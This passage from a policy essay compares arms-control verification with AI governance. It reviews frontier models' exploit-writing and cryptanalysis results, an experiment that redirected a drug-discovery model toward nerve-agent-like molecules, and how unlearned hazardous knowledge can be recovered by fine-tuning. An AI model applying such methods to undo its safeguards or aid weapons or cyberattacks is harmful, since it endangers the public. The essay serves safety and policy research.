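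American officials had already seen how hard it would be to check that a nuclear explosion was peaceful. In December 1964 discussions of a complete nuclear test ban, Ambassador Thompson of the State Department did not see how the United States could get assurances about peaceful explosions without revealing the technology of its own devices, according to an official history by ACDA (2025), the American arms control agency of the time. This is the trade-off that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because an inspection thorough enough to show whether an explosion was peaceful would have revealed too much.

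India, which never joined the NPT, showed how loosely the word "peaceful" could be used. According to a United Nations paper for the 2000 review conference, it announced in 1974 that it had exploded a nuclear device underground for peaceful purposes, and in May 1998 that it had carried out five nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, makes no exception for peaceful explosions. Its parties undertake not to carry out any weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).

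Hosted access fairly closely resembles the arrangement in Article V, since the operator keeps the weights, but it is harder to supervise. A nuclear explosion to dig a canal would have been a rare event at a known place and time, and observers could have attended each one. The operator of a popular model has to supervise an enormous number of requests, and a harmful one may look like an ordinary chemistry question.

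### Purpose rules for chemicals

Negotiators could not ban all poisonous chemicals, because industry depends on too many of them. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were all used as weapons in the First World War, and all three are key ingredients in many commercial products, according to *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention.

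The convention deals with such chemicals through a purpose rule, which prohibits things based on their intended use. Its lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Article II, as the OPCW publishes it, counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the convention allows. The allowed purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity; and law enforcement. A waterworks can therefore legally keep a tank of chlorine, but the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon in law as soon as its owner decides to release it over a village.

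The Chemical Weapons Convention lists only the purposes that are allowed, so every other purpose is forbidden by default. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Because the definition is based on effects, it covers newly invented poisons without an amendment.

A rule about intentions would be nearly useless if inspectors had to take the owner's word for them, so the convention also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the purpose. Antidote research could plausibly explain a small amount of the nerve agent sarin, which has virtually no peaceful uses, but not a warehouse full of it. Equipment can also be evidence of intent. A shell specifically designed to spread a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon even when empty, as does equipment specifically designed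 for use with such shells.

The same reasoning helps to classify factories. A plant counts as a chemical weapons production facility if it is designed to make a chemical that could serve as a weapon and the country has no permitted use for more than a tonne of that chemical a year. Plants with a capacity below a tonne are exempt.

Routine checks rely on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where inspectors look. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* sets out the timetable for declarations. Within 90 days of the end of each year, a government reports past activities involving chemicals on all three schedules and organic chemicals outside them. It must declare planned activities at least 90 days before the year begins for Schedule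 1 chemicals, and 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. OPCW staff follow up by inspecting military and industrial sites and monitoring trade in the scheduled chemicals, according to the organisation's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026).

The rule covers more chemicals than the checks do. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, although OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* acknowledges that it has recently been used as a weapon again. A government that used it as a weapon would break the convention, but the routine declarations would be unlikely to give any warning.

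Syria is a harder test, because it had joined the convention and declared a weapons programme. Over 11 years, OPCW staff found numerous gaps and inconsistencies in that declaration. Finding them was valuable, but the staff could not make the government tell the truth. They got a new opportunity to establish the full extent of the programme only after the Assad government fell, when they visited undeclared sites and interviewed former officials.

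An AI treaty could borrow the purpose rule almost word for word. The condition about types and quantities would be much harder to borrow, because a model's answer to a poisoner may be no longer than its answer to a medicinal chemist. Records of users' requests might supply some of the missing evidence, but only when people use the model through a hosted service.

### The same rule without inspectors

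The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and has 185 parties. Its purpose rule, quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, is much like the chemical one. Parties may never hold germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. They also may not hold weapons or equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

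Quantity is a weaker clue for biological weapons, because germs multiply. A stock small enough for vaccine research can be grown into a large one, so finding only a few vials tells an inspector little about how much the owner could have next month. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no standing inspectorate. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult that party or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* attributes the long absence of working verification to the number of parties involved, the spread of research capability and the overlap between civilian and military technology, all of which also apply to AI.

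Governments are still trying to fill the gap. A review conference in 2022 set up a working group to strengthen the convention and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years of deadlock. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). When it met in August 2026, delegates were still settling what future discussions of verification might cover. The session ended with five working days left in the group's mandate, according to Richard Guthrie in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Even a successful final session in December would produce only recommendations for the next review conference, in 2027, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

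The chemical and biological weapons conventions have similar central rules, but compliance with the chemical one is easier to check, mostly because it has lists of controlled chemicals, yearly declarations and inspectors, and because the industry's output comes in tonnes. The biological rule may still help, because it lets other states condemn a weapons programme as illegal and requires each party to prohibit such work on its own territory, but states must largely find out for themselves whether a rival is complying.

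### Two missiles with similar first stages

Negotiators have also had to tell a banned weapon from a permitted one that looked much the same. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. A Soviet plant in Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s.

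The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had physically similar first stages, and that each left the plant sealed in a canister of similar size and weight, on a similar railcar. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

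The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and check what came out of the gates, but they could not enter the plant. When a railcar was large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, they could weigh, measure and scan it to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened, to check that an SS-25 canister did not hold an SS-20. Soviet inspectors had matching rights to stop, weigh and measure large vehicles at a former rocket motor plant in Utah.

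Inspectors also had radiation detectors that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons coming from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The paper calls the missiles externally identical, which may be fair when they are in sealed canisters but leaves out the difference in their stages.

The system nearly broke down over CargoScan, the American X-ray scanner. Early in 1990 Soviet officials objected to the way it stored images on magnetic tape, to the operating procedures and to the radiation safety rules. On 1 March they refused to let the inspectors scan a railcar carrying a missile. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound for eight days while the two governments argued. On 9 March Soviet officials moved it out, and two more missiles left the plant without a scan. The American Secretary of State officially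 protested. Experts from both sides then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner. It was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Both governments wanted the treaty to succeed and had already agreed in detail what the inspectors could do, yet they came close to a breakdown over how one machine recorded its images. Engineers designing monitors for data centres should expect similar arguments, since a device that records too much may also collect secrets.

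Inspections at Votkinsk worked because the permitted and banned missiles differed in a way that inspectors could measure, and because missiles were too big to leave except through a gate. Inspectors could therefore check the missiles as they left and leave the rest of the factory alone. No comparable measurement of a model's weights separates permitted models from banned ones, and the weights can be sent out over a network.

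### Which of these facts AI shares

Where AI has a counterpart to the facts behind the nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, it is mostly in the computers that train and run a model, or in the operator's control over access. An inspector can learn little from the weights themselves.

| Method | Fact it relied on | Counterpart for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Put dangerous stages under an international authority (1946 plan, never tried) | Bomb-making began with uranium and needed huge plants, so unauthorised work was itself a warning | Partial. The largest training runs need conspicuous data centres. Fine-tuning and private use of open weights do not. |
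| Denature the material | Bombs and reactors need different properties, and reversal takes a separation plant | Uncertain. A developer can filter training data, but many useful and dangerous tasks draw on the same general skills. |
| Ban the explosive and inspect the material (NPT, Articles II and III) | The bomb is a distinct object, and its ingredients are scarce and measurable | Weak. A finished weapon may be recognisable, but weights can be copied without leaving a shortage. |
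| Supply the benefit and withhold the device (NPT, Article V) | The supplier keeps the device, and observers can attend each explosion | Good for withholding the weights, through hosted access. Weaker for supervision, because requests are so numerous. |
| Purpose rule with declarations and inspections (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Types, quantities and specially designed equipment give evidence of intent | Partial. An operator's records may show intent, but the amount of use need not. |
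| Purpose rule without standing verification (Biological Weapons Convention) | States rely on national laws, their own intelligence and political pressure | Available, with the same difficulty in proving a violation. |
| Check missiles at the factory gate (INF Treaty) | The missiles differed measurably and were too big to leave unseen | None for the weights. Shipments of advanced chips are a better candidate. |

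## Why the same model acquires helpful and harmful abilities

Denaturing works on uranium because bombs and reactors have somewhat different requirements for the metal. A developer could do something similar to a frontier model only if its harmful abilities differed from its helpful ones in a way the developer could use. How much they differ depends on the field.

### Abilities nobody aimed at

Pretraining on text teaches a model to predict which piece of a text comes next. For a text made of pieces w₁, w₂, w₃, …, training lowers the sum of −log *p*(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to piece wₜ after seeing the earlier ones. The formula has no term for chemistry, programming or harm. Developers choose the texts, and the model acquires whatever abilities help it predict them.

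Suppose a text contains a computer program followed by its output. A model that can work through the program step by step will predict the output better than one that has only picked up common phrases, so training favours weights that make this possible. But working through a program also shows where it does something its author never intended, which is how people find many security flaws. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as writing code that passes a set of tests. This rewards careful reasoning and persistence, which are useful for almost any task.

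Harmful tasks require both facts and skills. A developer can try to keep facts, such as the recipe for a poison, out of the training data. But a model learns skills, such as reading code or planning an experiment, from millions of harmless texts, and removing any one of them would make no difference. The more a harmful task depends on skill, the harder it is to keep a model from learning it by filtering the training data.

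### Finding a flaw, fixing it and exploiting it

Software security depends mostly on skill. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what it shouldn't. A patch repairs the flaw, and an exploit is code or data that uses it, for instance to take over a computer. Writing a patch and writing an exploit both require understanding the flaw.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this. It attributes the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and reports that these improvements also made the model much better at patching vulnerabilities.

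This is the developer's own account, and it rules out only a deliberate aim. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the training data was a private mix that included public material from the internet. People have discussed software flaws there for decades, so the data probably included a good deal about attacks. But that alone cannot explain how the model found flaws that nobody had reported.

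Carlini and colleagues tested for such discoveries by putting a program and its source code on an isolated system and asking the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and repeated this as needed. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a demonstration proving that the flaw was real. A maintainer needs such a report to repair the flaw, but an attacker could use the same report as a starting point.

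The model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest that Anthropic described was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found it in a search of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them.

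Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that an attacker needs both. For a short time, models were much better at the first. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model until then, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Given a set of Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

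In March, an agreement that exempted models able to repair software but not attack it would have exempted Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had not designed this gap between the model's abilities, and general progress closed it within a month. The gap was also partly a matter of degree, because Opus 4.6 did sometimes succeed at attacks.

University researchers have since built harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on one called ExploitBench, which uses 41 since-repaired flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome and many other programs. Mythos Preview gained full control of that software in 21 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one succeeded twice with its own special tools. The test gives each model the patch for the flaw it is supposed to exploit. A patch shows where the software was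 weak, so a defender who publishes one also helps attackers target people who have not yet installed it.

A complete cyberattack takes more than an exploit. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Some of the missing skills, such as moving through a network unnoticed, are less useful for repairing code, although companies hire people to practise them in authorised tests. Attack and defence therefore overlap most in work on the code itself.

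A model that makes both attackers and defenders more skilled does not necessarily favour attackers. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now a standard way to protect software. Anthropic expects language models to favour defenders too in the long run, after a difficult transition. It initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. By September it was offering a later model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. The safeguards changed what customers could do with each form, but the underlying model kept both its helpful and its harmful abilities.

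### Attacks and proofs in cryptography

The overlap is closer still in cryptography, because trying to break a code is the normal way to find out whether it is safe. No one can prove outright that most practical encryption is secure, so cryptographers come to trust a system after capable people have attacked it for years and failed.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two improved attacks that the company's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use. Attacks on simplified ciphers also help cryptographers measure how large a safety margin the full version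 has.

A second set of results followed on 30 November, this time from an internal research version of Claude. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem to be very hard even for a quantum computer, and several new encryption standards rely on this. The standards use structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern. The pattern makes encryption more efficient than it is with unstructured lattices, but it might also help an attacker.

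Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic published four papers, one describing a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices and three supporting the security of lattice-based encryption. A single model thus produced both the attack and the supporting results, working in the same branch of mathematics.

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), studied the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack is important because of how the computation it requires grows with *n*, the size of each component of a structured lattice. If the number of components stays fixed, the attack takes about 2 raised to a power proportional to (log *n*)² steps. An exponential attack would take 2 raised to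 a power proportional to *n* itself. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would double the exponential attack's exponent, but it raises the new attack's exponent by only about a quarter. Making each component larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

The two standards that CIRG examined, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are not in immediate danger. Both keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security, and at that size the new attack is far slower than older ones. CIRG estimates that it would take many more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. But CIRG expects the attack to improve and does not know whether the improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. About 70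 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already relies on ML-KEM.

CIRG also counts the lack of a better attack on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure. It asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent. A failed attack is useful evidence for defenders only if the model that attempted it was good at attacking. An agreement that kept models too weak to threaten encryption would therefore also prevent defenders from using them to test it.

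The work in this case was peaceful rather than hostile because of what Anthropic did with the discovery. The company showed the results to several members of the panel two weeks before publishing them. An intelligence agency could run the same search on the same model and keep the results secret.

### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

The best-known demonstration in chemistry is several years old and used a specialised model. The organisers of an international conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to test this on their own program, MegaSyn.

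A drug-discovery program proposes molecules, predicts their properties and uses the scores to guide its next proposals. Drug designers want molecules that act on a disease without poisoning the patient, so predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reversed this part of the score and directed the search towards compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. The program proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). They included known chemical weapons and new structures that the model predicted would be more toxic than VX.

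Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Some of the predictions may be wrong, and turning a design into a weapon would take much more work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a program and how many candidates it would then produce, but not how toxic any particular candidate was.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. This is a fair point about the immediate danger. A poisoner with a well-documented nerve agent to copy has little need for thousands of untested alternatives, and making the chemical is probably the harder part. New agents would matter more to a government hoping to stay off the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, though the purpose rule would still cover them.

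The experiment also suggests why the abilities overlap. A program can't steer away from toxic molecules unless it can recognise them, so the knowledge that makes it dangerous also makes its drugs safer. Removing that knowledge would leave a drug designer with a worse tool. Designing safe drugs requires the program to predict the harm itself, unlike writing software, where general skill happens to serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

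Later developers have tried to guard against misuse without giving up this knowledge. *HybridMolGen*, a molecule-generating system from 2026, could also produce toxic compounds or designer drugs, as its developers acknowledge. They have added a compulsory filter that rejects molecules with high predicted toxicity, and they promise safety constraints on the models they release. The filter is sensible, but it relies on predicting toxicity, as MegaSyn did, and it works only if users cannot switch it off.

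MegaSyn was not a frontier model, so a treaty that restricted only general-purpose systems would not have covered it. MIRI's draft leaves room for narrow medical applications, which is reasonable in a treaty about losing control of very capable AI, because a program that ranks molecules will not escape human control. But negotiators worried about chemical weapons could not assume that a narrow medical model was harmless.

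### Specific knowledge and ordinary competence in biology

Helpful and harmful abilities seem easier to separate in biology, at least in theory. Most biologists never need the knowledge that raises special concern, such as which changes would make a particular germ more dangerous or how someone might spread it. A developer could leave much of this knowledge out of a model and still have a useful assistant for a hospital laboratory or a school, though specialists in vaccines and outbreaks would need some of it.

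The rest of what a weapon-maker needs is ordinary laboratory skill. A vaccine researcher also has to grow cells, keep samples free of contamination, interpret confusing measurements and work out why an experiment failed. A model that helps the researcher with these problems also helps the weapon-maker. Removing these skills from the model would defeat the purpose of a biology assistant.

Filtering a model's training data should probably work better against someone copying a known weapon than against someone inventing a new one. Copying relies heavily on existing information, some of which a developer can identify and remove, although it also requires practical skill. Inventing a weapon requires the ability to do original research, which people also want in a model that helps develop medicines.

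Anthropic made a similar division in its risk assessment of Mythos Preview. It judged the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even if the model were generally available. Both judgments were much the same as for earlier models, although Mythos Preview was more capable. In software, by contrast, the same advance in general ability made the model much better at exploiting vulnerabilities.

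One likely reason is that software can be tested on the computer where the model works. The model can try an exploit and, if it fails, try again within minutes. A biological experiment needs equipment, materials and someone to carry it out, and the result may take days. These obstacles keep better advice from leading directly to a weapon. A risk rating also reflects safeguards and physical obstacles, so a steady rating does not mean that the model's biological knowledge has stopped improving.

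### Measuring how closely danger follows general ability

If harmful abilities come from general training, models that are better overall should also do better on tests of dangerous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this as part of a broader study of whether popular AI safety tests measure anything different from general ability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's score on this combination became its general-ability score. They then ranked the models by general ability and by their results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and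 calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they had no consistent relationship.

| Subject of the hazard test | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with computing used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues put a minus sign on these figures because they rate a model as safer the less it knows about dangerous subjects. The second column covers only models whose training computation they could determine or estimate.

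The general-ability score accounts for 70.8 percent of the variation in the twelve ordinary tests, so a typical one has a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708) with the score. Comparing this figure with those for the hazard tests is rough, because the table uses rank correlations and the twelve tests helped define the score. Still, it suggests that the hazard tests followed general ability about as closely as an ordinary test of mathematics or medicine did.

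Ren and colleagues also measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Resistance to three types of jailbreak had correlations with general ability of between −0.28 and −0.43, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to manipulate. As models improved, they gained more dangerous knowledge but did not become more likely to withhold it, so developers would have to work on resistance to misuse separately.

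These models are weak by current standards, and WMDP tests what a model knows more than what it can do. The exploit tests of 2026 cover far more capable models and harder tasks. In ExploitGym, a collection of 898 repaired flaws described by Cheng and colleagues, Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases and Mythos Preview in 157. The stronger model overall was again the more dangerous one, but a rank correlation cannot show the size of the jump, because two models can be adjacent in a ranking even when one succeeds ten times as often as the other. A regulator who knew only that danger rises with general ability would not have known when to expect such a jump.

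### Why a correlation does not prove inseparability

A correlation between two abilities does not show whether one can be taught without the other. In schools that teach both French and German, pupils who are good at French are often good at German too. If a school dropped German, it would still produce good French speakers, and the correlation would disappear. Reading French and writing French are also correlated, but a school would struggle to teach one without improving the other.

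Ren and colleagues compared finished models, most of which had learned from broad collections of text. A larger model trained on more data learns more about both medicine and poisons, so it scores higher on both. This would happen even if a developer could remove the dangerous material without harming the rest. The wide range of models strengthens the pattern, because scores on almost any two tests of knowledge will tend to rise together when a comparison includes both very small models and much larger ones.

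Ren and colleagues did not treat the correlation as proof that the abilities were inseparable. They considered WMDP a good safety test partly because general progress makes the result worse, so a developer has to suppress the dangerous knowledge specifically to improve it. The test would be of little use if developers couldn't do this.

Attempts to separate helpful from harmful abilities can also fail in ways that a correlation would not show. A model might score badly on questions about dangerous biology but still have all the laboratory skills needed to use the answers, which a user could find in a book. Or it might lack an ability today but acquire it after a little fine-tuning, as a good French speaker might learn Italian in a few months.

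Only an experiment can settle how far two abilities can be separated. A developer has to train or alter a model so that it lacks the harmful ability, compare it with an otherwise identical model on useful tasks, and then measure how much effort it takes to restore the harmful ability. Developers have tried this for dangerous knowledge in biology, where there are specific facts to remove. It is much harder to see what they would remove from a model to stop it finding software flaws while leaving it able to repair them.

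## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

A technically peaceful model would lack the dangerous ability whatever its user wanted, like reactor fuel that can't work as a bomb. To be worth exempting, it would have to stay useful in neighbouring subjects, and the dangerous ability would have to stay gone even if someone tried to restore it. The second requirement matters most for open-weight models.

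Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model in three ways. Unlearning trains a finished model to forget a subject. Data filtering keeps the subject out of the training data. Localisation lets the model learn the subject but confines the knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Nearly all the published experiments use small models and fairly harmless subjects that stand in for dangerous ones.

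Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. They measure text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model's loss on a text is its average prediction error, so a high loss on medical articles suggests that the model knows little medicine.

### Unlearning a subject after training

Unlearning needs two collections of text, one on the subject to forget and one on the subjects to keep. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the lists of numbers that a model converts text into. Fine-tuning pushes the numbers for the unwanted subject towards a random list and keeps the numbers for everything else close to their old values. When someone asks about the unwanted subject, the rest of the network receives only noise, so the model answers badly.

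Removing dangerous knowledge from an existing model takes less compute than training a new one, and it works well on ordinary tests. But most of the knowledge seems to survive. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to models learning to suppress the knowledge instead of erasing it. Someone who fine-tunes away the suppression recovers the knowledge without having to teach it to the model again.

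Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how fast a model relearns removed knowledge. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, removed biology by several methods, and then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles. The unlearned model was as good at biology as an ordinary one after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology, while models that had never read the biology articles needed 325 to 350 steps.

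A model can even regain unlearned knowledge by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a related technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text quickly undid it, so a company adapting such a model for a harmless purpose could unintentionally restore dangerous knowledge. Newer methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that removes knowledge very thoroughly at first, but retraining the model on the removed material still weakens the effect. An agreement should therefore treat an open-weight model as if it still had any knowledge that unlearning removed.

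### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data happens before the model has learned anything, so there should be much less dangerous knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had another AI model list the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. Their stronger filter deleted every match, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. Their weaker filter used a classifier to check the matches from the final stage and kept nearly half of them.

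Each filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart trained on 550 billion tokens, so any difference between them should come from the missing documents. The main test was the biology part of WMDP, the set of hazard questions that Ren and colleagues also used. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version that never showed the model the options side by side. In that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

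O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training.

The filter was crude, though. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the study's classifier is set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. The rest of what it deletes is harmless, and much of that is presumably biology that a vaccine researcher would want a model to know.

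Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove single tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. A news article about a war may contain two sentences about a disease, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the entire article. Such fragments can matter if they are left in. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

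Rathi and Radford aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. The word "virus" may refer to a germ or to a computer program, so they needed labels that took account of context. They got these labels from features inside an existing model that respond to medical content, then trained a small classifier to reproduce them with little compute. When the classifier marked a token in the training data as medical, they either left it out of the training signal or did that and also replaced it with a placeholder.

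Hiding the tokens worked best. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model's loss on medical articles matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so computing power grew with the square of size, and a 7,000-fold difference in computing power corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size. The filtered model therefore predicted medical text roughly as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would. Filtering whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing power.

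The model with hidden tokens scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other sciences. One filtered model wrongly said that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse if very capable models could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

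### Confining the knowledge to a part that can be deleted

A filter gives everyone the same ignorant model, including the people who study outbreaks. A developer could train a full version for them separately, but at the frontier that might mean paying for pretraining twice. Localisation produces both versions from one run. It grew out of *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. The method that Shilov and colleagues used on Wikipedia goes as follows:

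1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for biology. Shilov and colleagues set aside one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which relate different parts of a text to one another, and 64 of 4,096 other processing units.
2. When the model trains on a biology article, only the reserved weights change.
3. When it trains on an article that is clearly about something else, the developer switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
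4. Articles without a confident label train the whole network in the usual way.
5. After training, the developer saves the full model and makes a copy in which the reserved weights are zero. The copy is the reduced version.

Step 4 lets little biology leak into the rest of the network, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology mostly changes the reserved weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured the leak in a separate experiment, training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the rest of the network knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

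The reduced Wikipedia model took 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as a strictly filtered model, but its training was about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a less common programming language. Since each module can be on or off, one training run yields 16 versions. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the versions with modules removed closely matched models trained separately on filtered data. But removal was far from complete when the data was poorly labelled. With half the training data unlabelled, the reduced versions predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60 percent of the way through its training, compared with 85 percent for the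 filtered models.

Localisation would suit an agreement that gave the public a reduced model and approved laboratories the full one. This arrangement resembles the NPT's plan for peaceful nuclear explosions, under which the supplier would have kept the device. But the full model has to exist for this to work, and it is a file on the developer's computers. A government that received only the reduced model could not tell from it who was using the full one.

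### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The most direct evidence on the downsides of removing knowledge comes from biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on nearly 50 million protein sequences. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a text model learns to predict words. The team's broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the sequences.

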